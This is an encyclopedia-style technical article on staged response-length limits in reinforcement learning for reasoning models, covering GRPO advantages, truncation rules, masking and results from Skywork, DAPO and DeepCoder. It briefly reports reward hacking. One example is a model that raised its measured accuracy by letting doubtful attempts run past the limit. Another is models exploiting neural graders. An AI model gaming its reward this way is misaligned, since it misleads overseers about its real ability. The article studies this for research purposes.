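# Staged Length Limits in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Models

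## Reasoning models, length limits and why training began with short ones

A staged length limit is a method of training language models that reason in writing. The developer cuts off the model's responses at a set length and raises that limit as training proceeds. A typical schedule starts at 8,000 tokens and ends at 24,000 or 32,000. The practice spread through openly published training recipes in 2025, largely because long responses take a lot of compute to generate. Developers have since disagreed about whether it helps or harms the finished model.

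Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. In ordinary English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, so 8,000 tokens is about 6,000 words. Papers abbreviate thousands as "k", and the round figure often stands for a power of two (32k for 32,768).

### Reasoning models and verifiable rewards

The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write such text at length. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the process formally. Given a problem *x*, the model samples a sequence of thoughts *z*₁, *z*₂, … *z*ₘ, each depending on the problem and the earlier thoughts, and then samples an answer *y* that depends on the problem and all the thoughts. *100 Days After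 DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, lists that model, OpenAI's o-series and QwQ as reasoning models, and describes self-verification and reflection as typical of their reasoning.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the usual way to teach the habit. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, either by comparing a final mathematical answer with the known one or by running code against test cases. The reward is usually 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it avoided using neural networks as graders for reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. But when a program checks only the result, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation. Moonshot therefore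 removed multiple-choice and true/false questions from Kimi k1.5's training set, along with any question whose answer a model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning.

A rollout is one complete response sampled from the model during training. Training repeats a cycle in which the model writes several rollouts for each problem in a batch, the checker scores them, and a weight update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, used 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts each. Its 10,400 steps required more than five million responses, so response length greatly affects the cost of training.

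### The advantage and its sign

Many open recipes turn scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older algorithm it replaced, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well a response is going. GRPO drops that network and compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other. If *G* rollouts receive rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

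$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size sets how hard the update pushes. Only a response's standing among its peers on the same prompt counts, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses.

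If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 12 are correct, each correct rollout gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that step.

In the basic form of GRPO, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a false start or a good idea. A response cut off before its answer normally counts as a failure, however sound its reasoning up to that point, so the length limit influences what the model learns. GRPO's full objective also includes a clipping rule, which discourages large changes in a single update. Many versions add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy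 of itself.

### Response limit, input length and context window

The length limit, *T*, is the largest number of tokens a response may have during training. A rollout that reaches *T* before giving a final answer is a truncated response, and the truncation rate is the share of rollouts that are truncated. The input length is the number of tokens in the prompt, which is small for a contest problem but can be very large for a task that involves reading documents. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once, counting both prompt and response, so input length plus *T* must fit within it. The Qwen2.5-Math base models in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) have a 4k window, so the researchers allowed 3k tokens for the response, which leaves about 1k for the problem.

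The literature often doesn't distinguish these terms clearly. Zhang and colleagues discuss maximum response length under the heading "Context Length", and Moonshot describes its work as scaling the context window of reinforcement learning. Both mainly increase how much text the model itself may write.

Raising *T* also differs from lengthening the context window in pretraining, the earlier phase in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, *T* limits how much of an existing window the model may fill with its own reasoning. Developers lengthen the window itself by training on long sequences, so that the model can use material far back in its input. Kimi k1.5 went through such a phase, which extended its window to 131,072 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses followed, first at 32k tokens and then at 128k. These stages also go from short to long, but they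 involve no rewards or truncated attempts.

### Why long rollouts dominate the cost

A language model writes one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. For every token, the processor (GPU) has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which limits speed more than the arithmetic does. The training step uses the GPU far more efficiently because it can process the tokens of the finished text in parallel.

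Longer responses also increase the work done in attention, the mechanism by which each new token draws on all the earlier ones. For a prompt of *P* tokens and a response of *L*, the number of token pairs is roughly *PL* + *L*²/2. When the prompt is short, going from 8k to 24k response tokens triples the number of generation steps and multiplies the attention work by about nine, so total compute rises by a factor between three and nine. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) gives training compute, which can grow with the square of the length, as the usual reason for capping rollouts.

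Long responses also delay synchronous training, because the system cannot update the weights until the last rollout in the batch has finished. Response lengths are very uneven. In *RollPacker*'s (2025) runs with a 14-billion-parameter model and a 16k-token limit, three quarters of the responses stayed below about 1,100 tokens, while the longest ran up to the limit. *SortedRL* (2026) reports a batch of 512 in which 80% of responses finished within 3k tokens and 5% could run to the limit. *APRIL* (2025) found the same pattern on three datasets. In *BatchGen*'s (2026) traces, with 256 rollouts spread over 16 GPUs, the last eight or fewer rollouts, each longer than 40k tokens, accounted for 30 to 80% of rollout time.

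Estimates of the share of training time spent on rollouts differ. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured 32-billion-parameter models at a 16k limit and found that rollouts took 91% of training time for mathematics and 84% for code. At 32k or more, the share passed 95%. *RollPacker* gives about 70% at the same 16k limit. Average response length probably explains much of the gap, since the mean response in one *History Rhymes* run grew from 1k to 10k tokens over 320 steps, far above *RollPacker*'s typical response. The newest measurements, in *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026), cover only the time wasted by idle and poorly used GPUs. This was about 17 to 24% of GPU hours on mathematics problems, where the longest response reached 28k tokens, and up to 40% on a database task with tool calls. Each paper proposes a remedy, so the researchers had reason to pick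 workloads that show the problem clearly, but the papers agree on its cause.

A length limit caps how long a batch waits for its slowest rollout. With *T* at 8k, the longest possible wait is the time it takes to generate 8k tokens, a third of the maximum at 24k. Engineers can also reduce the wait without changing *T*. Jacob and colleagues' system starts training on finished rollouts while the rest are still running, for a speed-up of as much as 1.36 times. Asynchronous systems go further and train on rollouts from slightly older versions of the model, at some risk to stability. A team with such tools has less to gain from a short limit.

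### The tests and how researchers score them

Three tests recur in this literature. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. It has 30 problems a year, split between two exams, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes checking trivial. LiveCodeBench uses hidden test cases to score solutions to programming-contest problems. Its makers keep adding problems, so papers cite a version or a range of dates. GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and most papers use its "Diamond" subset.

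Models answer with some randomness, so a single attempt at each problem is a poor measure. Researchers sample *k* responses per problem and average. DeepSeek defines pass@1 for a problem as

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is 1 if response *i* is correct and 0 if not, and then averages over problems. It used 64 samples for AIME and GPQA and 8 for LiveCodeBench. The measure avg@k is the same quantity with the number of samples in its name. Neither should be confused with pass@k for larger *k*, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, or with majority voting, which scores the most common answer. The choice matters: DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached 77.9% on AIME 2024 by pass@1 and 86.7% by majority vote.

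Sampling more answers per problem does not make up for having few problems. Zavidnyi and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of about ±10 percentage points for mid-range scores on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, with 16 samples each. On a single year's test, one problem is worth 3.3 points. Comparisons between two models on the same problems are somewhat more precise, but a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one training recipe is better than another.

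A score also depends on the evaluation limit, the maximum number of tokens allowed per response during testing, which can differ from *T*. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, before training it further. At an evaluation limit of 8k, it scored 9.2% on AIME, and the limit cut off 95% of its responses. At 64k, it scored 78.8%.

### From one fixed limit to staged schedules

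In early 2024, length limits were short enough that there was little reason to stage them. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, trained on school and competition mathematics with 64 rollouts per question and a single limit of 1,024 tokens throughout. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed that accuracy could rise with much longer reasoning, but OpenAI did not publish the training recipe.

Kimi k1.5 followed in January 2025 with reinforcement learning at lengths of up to 128k tokens. Moonshot found that performance on hard reasoning tests kept improving as the length grew. In its experiments on a smaller model, accuracy and response length rose together, and length rose fastest on the harder tests. Because nearly everything improves over a training run, this correlation does not isolate the effect of length. The report does not list length limits by stage, and the curriculum it describes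 moved from easy problems to hard ones.

Moonshot made such lengths practical with a technique it calls partial rollouts. The system gives each rollout a fixed token budget per iteration. If a response exceeds the budget, the system saves the unfinished text in a buffer and lets the model continue it in the next iteration, so a long response grows in segments while other workers go on with shorter ones. Only the newest segment has to be generated, and the developers can leave older segments out of the update. The system also detects repetitive text and stops it early. Unlike truncation at *T*, reaching the budget pauses a response without scoring it as a failure. However, older versions of the model wrote the earlier segments. He and colleagues explain that interrupting responses often fills the training data with this stale text, while interrupting them rarely leaves GPUs idle again.

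DeepSeek-R1 appeared in the same month. A later revision of its report says that R1-Zero was trained with a limit of 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterwards, and that accuracy and response length jumped at the change. The word "wait", a sign of the model reconsidering its work, also became much more frequent after about step 8,000. DeepSeek attributes the jump in accuracy and length to the higher limit. This is plausible given the timing, but the report describes no parallel run that stayed at 32,768.

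In February 2025, the DeepScaleR project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8k tokens, then 16k, then 24k, a schedule that others copied. Skywork-OR1 took the same approach up to 32k. Not every project used stages. A May 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues also lists Light-R1, which had a single limit of 24k and responses that settled at around 9k, and DAPO, which had a limit of 16k and responses of around 5k. In mid-2025, the Chinese company Zhipu AI reported that its open model GLM-4.5 got better results from training at full length from the start. In November 2026, Zavidnyi and colleagues raised a different objection, budget internalization, in which models trained under a fixed limit barely use or benefit from additional tokens when they later have them.

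## How a length limit changes what the model is rewarded for

Under a length limit, a rollout earns a reward only if it reaches a correct answer within the limit. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes this rule as a binary reward, which is 1 for a correct response of at most *T* tokens and 0 otherwise. A team that sets *T* purely to save compute therefore trains on the same reward as a team that wants shorter answers. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) call truncation the simplest length penalty. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) gives a general formula for length-based rewards and treats truncation as the special case where the separate term for correctness is zero.

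### Finishing in time and answering correctly

The Skywork-OR1 models come from the Chinese company Skywork AI, which started from small models that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, show that a limit splits the expected reward into two factors. Let *r* be the reward of a response *y*, and |*y*| its length in tokens. Any response longer than *T* has *r* = 0, so it changes nothing to multiply *r* by an indicator that equals 1 when |*y*| ≤ *T* and 0 otherwise. The average of that product is the probability of finishing times the average reward among responses that finish:

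$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\cdot\mathbf{1}\{|y|\le T\}\big] = \Pr(|y|\le T)\times\mathbb{E}\big[r \,\big|\, |y|\le T\big]$$

The equation holds for every problem where the model has some chance of finishing, and the training objective averages the product over problems. Training can therefore raise the reward by getting more responses to finish or by making finished responses more accurate.

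The average reward can rise while the accuracy of finished responses falls. Suppose a correct finished response earns 1 and any other response earns 0. If 60% of responses finish and 70% of those are correct, the average reward is 0.42. If the share that finishes then rises to 90% while the accuracy of finished responses drops to 60%, the average reward rises to 0.54.

Something similar happened in the first stage of training Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. With *T* at 8k, the limit cut off about 40% of responses in the initial steps. If every response had finished, with the same accuracy as those that did, the reward would have been two thirds higher. The training reward rose over the first 100 steps, mainly because the truncation rate fell sharply. The accuracy of finished responses also fell sharply during this period. It began to trend slightly upward and contribute to the gain only after about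 step 100.

The fall in accuracy has at least two possible explanations. To finish sooner, the model may have dropped checks that used to catch its errors. Or the mix of finished responses may have changed. Hard problems tend to draw long responses, so the responses that newly fit under the limit were probably attempts at harder problems, which would lower the average even if the model did no worse on any single problem. The published curves average over all problems, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a rising reward early in a short stage is poor evidence that the model reasons better. Developers can also weaken the incentive to finish early by scoring truncated responses differently, such as by leaving them out of the update.

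### One group of eight rollouts

The same effect appears inside a single GRPO group. Suppose the model writes eight responses to one problem. Three reach the correct answer within 8k tokens, three reach a wrong answer within 8k, and two would reach the correct answer at 10k and 12k.

For rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's advantages depend only on the group size *G* and the number of correct responses *k*. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, give the closed form:

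$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

With *T* at 8k, the checker counts three correct responses. Each of them gets an advantage of √(5/3), or about +1.29. Each of the other five gets about −0.77, so the two long responses get the same penalty as the three wrong ones. With *T* at 16k, the checker counts five correct responses, so the two long ones get about +0.77 and the wrong ones about −1.29. With *T* at 11k, the response that needs 10k tokens gets +1 and the one that needs 12k gets −1.

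The first 8k tokens of each long response are identical in all these cases. The update makes that text, including any sound steps in it, less likely under the short limit and more likely under the long one. The short limit also weakens the penalty for wrong answers, from −1.29 to −0.77, because the penalty is now spread across unfinished answers too. Liu, Dong and colleagues report that words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which mark a change of course, are generally more frequent in longer responses. Penalizing truncated responses therefore probably discourages those habits more than others.

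Truncation also makes the training signal noisier, since a good line of reasoning can count as a failure if it runs a few hundred tokens over the limit. Before training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Liu, Dong and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 512 questions under four limits. The average variance of the advantages rose from 0.29 at a limit of 16,000 tokens to 0.40 at 4,000. They regard the higher variance as a source of instability and biased updates.

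### How hard a problem looks depends on the limit

If all eight responses in the example had needed more than 8k tokens, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would not have learned to be briefer. The model therefore learns to shorten its responses from problems that it sometimes solves within the limit.

Groups without any success can be very common under a tight limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained with a 4k limit and found that, at the start, all 16 rollouts got zero reward on nearly half of the prompts, mostly because all 16 ran past the limit. The remaining training signal came from problems the model could already solve briefly.

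A problem that looks impossible at one length limit may be well within the model's ability at a longer one. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by sampling eight responses per problem and calling a problem hard if none was correct. The test used mathematics problems, leaving out those that a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, solved every time. Of these problems, 33.1% were hard at a limit of 16k tokens and 10.6% were hard at 64k, so about two thirds of the apparent difficulty at 16k came from the limit.

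Eight samples give only a rough label, because a model that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts about two times in three. But this applies at both limits, so it does not explain the drop. Lu and colleagues conclude that a truncated response shows only that the model produced no complete solution within the budget. They also apply a stricter test, checking whether at least one correct response ends on its own before the limit.

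Developers commonly discard problems on which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, but which problems these are depends on *T*. In a corpus of about 78,000 open-source mathematics problems, Lu and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b had a mixture of successes and failures on only 12.2% at a 32k limit. It failed every attempt on 6.3% and solved the rest every time. A team that filtered its data at 8k would throw away problems that the model could learn from in a later stage at 24k. It would also keep some problems that are informative at 8k but too easy at 24k.

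### A hard limit compared with a discount factor

In reinforcement learning, an older way to make a slow success worth less than a quick one is a discount factor γ, set slightly below 1. It shrinks a reward for every step that precedes it, so a correct answer after *K* tokens of reasoning earns γ^*K* instead of 1. But according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, so length alone does not change the final reward.

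Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, work out what a discount rewards. For γ close to 1, the expected discounted reward is approximately

$$J_\gamma \approx s\,\big(1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

where *s* is the probability of success and *L* is the average length of successful responses. Like the Skywork decomposition, this multiplies a measure of accuracy by a term for length. The length term under a hard limit is the share of all responses that finish, so a correct response of 7k tokens is worth as much as one of 2k when *T* is 8k. Under a discount, every token saved in a successful response adds a little reward.

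The table applies both rules to the group of eight, assuming that the six short responses take 4k tokens each. The discount in the last column halves the reward every 8k tokens, which is deliberately steep.

| Responses | Advantage, *T* = 8k | Advantage, *T* = 16k | Advantage, discount and *T* = 16k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct at 4k | +1.29 | +0.77 | +1.12 |
| One correct at 10k | −0.77 | +0.77 | +0.19 |
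| One correct at 12k | −0.77 | +0.77 | −0.03 |
| Three wrong at 4k | −0.77 | −1.29 | −1.18 |

Even with this steep discount, the long correct responses get far more reward than the wrong ones, whereas under the 8k limit both get the same. Ayoub and colleagues prove a more general result for a finite set of possible policies (ways of responding). If γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful responses. A hard limit does not guarantee this, because a policy that always succeeds at 12k tokens gets no reward when *T* is 8k.

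Their experiments fit the theory. On MATH, a set of competition problems, discounting cut the average response of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 491 to 385 tokens. Accuracy was 64.6% with discounting and 64.8% without it. However, the team picked the discount that gave the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted model's training accuracy, so we should expect some agreement in accuracy. The responses were also far shorter than those of the reasoning models that developers train in stages.

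Discounting becomes riskier as tasks get longer. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a discount shortens the effective horizon, so a model may fail to learn the value of a correct answer far beyond it. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a lower discount factor on the correctness reward made the model switch approaches more often and quickly give up on any that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete tasks across several apps and found that discounting shortened their attempts and led them to fail hard tasks. Undiscounted returns did better at all three model sizes. With the largest model, a rival method with a default discount of 0.95 per turn completed 57% of one set of test tasks, compared with 75% for plain GRPO. Ma and colleagues attribute the rival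 method's poor results to that discount.

As Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) point out in *Learning When to Think*, discounting also pushes the model toward shorter responses on every problem alike. GRPO can magnify this pressure. For example, if a group has eight correct responses, four of 1,000 tokens and four of 1,100, the discount from the table gives rewards of about 0.917 and 0.909. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the gap becomes advantages of +1 and −1, as large as if half the group had been wrong. A hard limit gives all eight the same reward, so their advantages are zero. Kassenaar and colleagues avoid the problem by not dividing by the standard deviation.

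The limit also puts some pressure on length below *T*, because a model cannot control its response length exactly. If its typical response is just under 8k, many will still run over, so shortening the average still raises the reward until few responses come near the limit. In one run by Liu, Dong and colleagues with a 4k limit, the average settled at about 2k. They attribute this to the many prompts on which all 16 rollouts got the same score, which they believe skewed training towards short, easy answers. When they discarded such prompts and sampled replacements, response length first fell quickly and then grew back to use most of the budget.

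### GRPO's division by response length

The way GRPO combines tokens into an update also puts pressure on length. In its original form, GRPO averages over the tokens within each response and then over the responses in the group. Each token of response *i* is therefore weighted in proportion to *A*ᵢ/|*o*ᵢ|, the response's advantage divided by its length. If two wrong answers have the same advantage but one is 2k tokens long and the other 8k, each token of the shorter answer gets four times the weight.

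*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) showed that dividing each response's loss by its length biases training in a direction that depends on the sign of the advantage. It reinforces short correct responses more strongly per token than long ones, so the model comes to prefer brevity when it is right. But it also penalizes long wrong responses less per token than short ones, so the model drifts towards long wrong answers. Responses can therefore grow longer during training without the reasoning getting better.

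Their remedy, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. They compared it with ordinary GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO curbed that growth, and wrong answers on the test problems became substantially shorter. All five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization that they examined had the same length bias, because they also divided by response length. One drawback, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), is that Dr. GRPO's updates have higher variance.

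Dr. GRPO's code divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens. If a developer divides by the length limit *T*, raising *T* from 8k to 24k in a staged schedule cuts each token's weight to a third, unless the developer keeps the old divisor.

A length limit and the division by length interact, because truncated responses are the longest in their group and always count as failures. In the example with *T* at 8k, each token of a truncated response gets half the penalty of a token in a 4k wrong answer. The division thus weakens the direct penalty on long responses, but it also strengthens the incentive to give short correct ones. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which concerns a model that lists objects in crowded images, describes a case where the second effect was stronger. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, and the division pushed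 the model to list fewer objects. A tight limit similarly favours shorter responses at the start of training.

Accuracy also affects whether responses get longer or shorter. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing by response length shortens responses when most are correct and lengthens them when most are wrong. They consider the effect modest in GRPO, where correct and wrong responses contribute about equally to each update. It was larger in GSPO, a related algorithm that compares the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens. GSPO's clipping rule discards more of the wrong responses, so the correct ones, which push towards shorter responses, have more influence on the update. When they trained the same vision-language model with each algorithm and changed nothing else, responses grew under GRPO and shrank under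 GSPO.

Division by response length cannot explain why truncation fell in the first 100 steps of the Skywork measurement, because He, Liu and colleagues had already removed it from their loss. They averaged over all tokens in the batch, which is usually called token averaging, whereas the original GRPO method uses sequence averaging.

Token averaging is also biased, because it gives each response a total weight proportional to its length. Huang and colleagues show that the ratio between the negative and positive sides of the update then depends on their average lengths. In the group of eight with *T* at 8k, the three correct responses average 4k tokens, while the five failures average 5.6k because two of them ran to the limit. Sequence averaging gives the two sides equal weight, but token averaging gives the failures 1.4 times as much weight as the correct responses. Truncation widens this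 gap because every response that reaches *T* without an answer counts as a failure.

In experiments with limits of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, neither method was better in every setting. Token averaging reached higher peak accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose response lengths varied widely. Sequence averaging did better at the end of training with Qwen3-1.7B, whose wrong answers were much longer than its correct ones. The two methods differed by less than three percentage points on average across six tests. Huang and colleagues' alternative averages tokens separately within the correct and wrong responses, then weights each group by its number of responses, so the length of truncated responses no longer affects the balance between encouragement and penalty. This method had the best final accuracy in three of four settings.

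## How truncated responses are scored

Most recipes score a truncated response as a wrong answer. Papers describe the reward as 0, −1 or "negative", but under GRPO these are equivalent as long as truncated responses and wrong answers get the same reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels any fixed shift or rescaling.

### The rules and what they do to one group

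Masking is the main alternative. It sets the advantage of a truncated response to zero, so that its tokens have no effect on the update. He, Liu and colleagues distinguish two versions, which differ in whether the response's zero reward still counts towards the group's mean and standard deviation:

$$A_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)} & |y_i| \le T \\ 0 & |y_i| > T \end{cases}$$

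In one version, *R* contains the rewards of the whole group, while the other leaves out truncated responses completely and includes only the rewards of the finished ones.

*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, instead penalizes length gradually as a response nears the limit. The penalty is added to a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else:

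$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le T - C \\ \dfrac{(T - C) - |y|}{C} & T - C < |y| \le T \\ -1 & |y| > T \end{cases}$$

Here *C* is the width of the penalty zone. DAPO set *T* to 20,480 tokens and *C* to 4,096, so the penalty began at 16,384, which surveys often give as DAPO's length limit. A correct response of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the zone, scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

A developer can also force an answer from a truncated response. In the version that Zavidnyi and colleagues tested, the system closes the reasoning, inserts the opening words of an answer and gives the model up to 120 more tokens to complete it. The checker then grades the result as usual.

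The table applies each rule to the earlier group of eight rollouts with *T* at 8k. The soft penalty row uses DAPO's rewards and assumes that the six short responses fall below the penalty zone. The last row assumes that both forced answers are right.

| Rule | Three correct | Three wrong | Two truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as wrong | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Zero advantage, kept in the average | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
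| Dropped from both | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Soft penalty | +1.22 | −0.41 | −1.22 |
| Forced answer | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |

The soft penalty is harshest on the two truncated responses, which get three times the penalty of the wrong ones. The reward still drops by two points at the limit. A correct response that ends just under *T* earns 0 and a truncated one earns −2, compared with +1 and −1 without the penalty. But the reward now also falls gradually before the limit, which encourages shorter responses before they reach it.

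### What masking leaves the model to optimize

Skywork's decomposition of the reward shows how the two versions of masking differ. For one problem, let *p* be the probability of finishing within *T* and *a* the accuracy of finished responses, so that the expected reward is *pa*. Leaving aside clipping and the division by the standard deviation, each rule pushes the model in the following direction on average when groups are large, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights:

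- Score as wrong: *p*∇*a* + *a*∇*p*
- Zero advantage, kept in the average: *p*∇*a* + (1 − *p*)*a*∇*p*
- Dropped from both: *p*∇*a*

The term with ∇*p* pushes the model to finish in time. Keeping truncated responses in the average multiplies this pressure by the truncation rate, which is a quarter in the group of eight. Some pressure remains because the zeros lower the mean, so the finished responses get positive advantages on balance. Dropping truncated responses from both calculations removes the pressure. The model is then penalized for wrong answers but not for unfinished ones, so it can raise its measured accuracy by letting doubtful attempts run past the limit.

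In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, a practitioner writing as kalomaze objects to excluding overlong responses from training because users of the finished model will still encounter them, and training on a filtered subset puts no direct pressure on that behavior.

### Skywork's comparison at 8k

He, Liu and colleagues compared scoring truncated responses as wrong with both versions of masking. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with *T* at 8k and 16 rollouts per prompt, and changed only the rule. They published the results as curves, which show these trends:

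| Rule | Truncation rate | Training accuracy, all responses | Training accuracy, finished responses | AIME 2024 at an evaluation limit of 32k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as wrong | Fell most | Rose | Fell sharply early on | Same for all three |
| Zero advantage, kept in the average | Between the other two | Rose | Fell sharply early on | Same for all three |
| Dropped from both | Rose steadily | Fell | Rose | Same for all three |

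The results fit the equations. When truncated responses were left out of training completely, the model was trained only on the accuracy of finished responses. That accuracy improved, but more and more responses failed to finish. He, Liu and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking.

The higher accuracy of finished responses does not seem to have come from better reasoning. Better reasoning should have raised the model's score at 32k, where the limit rarely cuts anything off, but that score did not improve. He, Liu and colleagues suggest that progress may also have stalled because fewer responses contributed to each update as truncation rose, which made the effective batch smaller.

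Scoring truncated responses as wrong gave the same accuracy at 32k as masking them, with much shorter responses, and accuracy rose further when Skywork later raised *T*. Skywork therefore did not use masking in its final recipe. But the comparison covers only a first stage at 8k and does not show whether a model trained with masking would have gained more or less from the next stage.

### DAPO's results

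*DAPO* introduced masking under the name "overlong filtering", on the grounds that penalizing sound reasoning for its length could confuse the model. The team trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B and scored it on AIME 2024 with 32 samples per problem. Plain GRPO reached 30%, and overlong filtering raised this to 36%. Adding a looser clipping rule, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, raised the score to 38%, and adding the soft penalty raised it to 41%. Two further changes raised it to 50%.

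The three points attributed to the soft penalty amount to only about one problem. The six points for filtering are better evidence, and *DAPO* also reports that filtering made training much more stable. But the final recipe may not have used filtering. According to documentation kalomaze quotes from verl, the training framework on which DAPO was built, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering because it overlapped with the soft penalty.

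*DAPO* says its filter masks the loss of truncated samples. Taken literally, this means their rewards still count in the group average, so training still somewhat favors responses that finish. Skywork found reward hacking in a version that also removes those rewards from the average, so its finding does not directly contradict DAPO's gains.

### DeepCoder

DeepCoder is the best-known model that was trained with masking and did well at longer limits. Luo, Tan and colleagues released it in 2025 as a joint project of the Berkeley group Agentica and the company Together AI. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and trained it on about 24,000 programming problems over two and a half weeks on 32 GPUs. They raised *T* from 16k to 32k at step 180.

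The model card for Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview* gives scores on LiveCodeBench of 54% for the 16k stage and 58% for the 32k stage. The team then tested the best checkpoint from the second stage at three evaluation limits:

| Model | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| DeepCoder | 45.6% | 57.9% | 60.6% |

DeepCoder gained 2.7 points when the response limit rose from 32k to 64k tokens, although it had never produced a response longer than 32k in training. The starting model gained nothing from the same increase. At 16k, DeepCoder did worse than the starting model, which Agentica attributes to its longer responses often hitting the limit. According to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*, the average response grew from 8,000 to 17,500 tokens during training, so a typical response no longer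 fitted within 16k.

Agentica credits masking for the gain at 64k. In VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the developers explain that they did not want to penalize the model for "thoughtful but lengthy outputs". Masking may well have helped, but Agentica also removed the KL penalty, loosened the clipping rule and doubled *T*, all of which could lengthen responses. The model card includes no run that differed only in masking.

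DeepCoder's limit was also fairly loose. The starting model scored only 2.8 points lower at 16k than at 32k, so the first stage cut off few responses that would have been correct. In a test on a smaller model with a much tighter limit, Zavidnyi and colleagues found that masking did little to preserve the benefit of extra tokens.

### Why masking helps under some limits and not others

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, tested masking at four successive length limits in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Each stage started from the better model from the previous stage. Masking clearly helped at 8k, where the limit initially cut off about 30% of responses. It helped less at 16k and made almost no difference at 24k. At 32k, the model did better without it.

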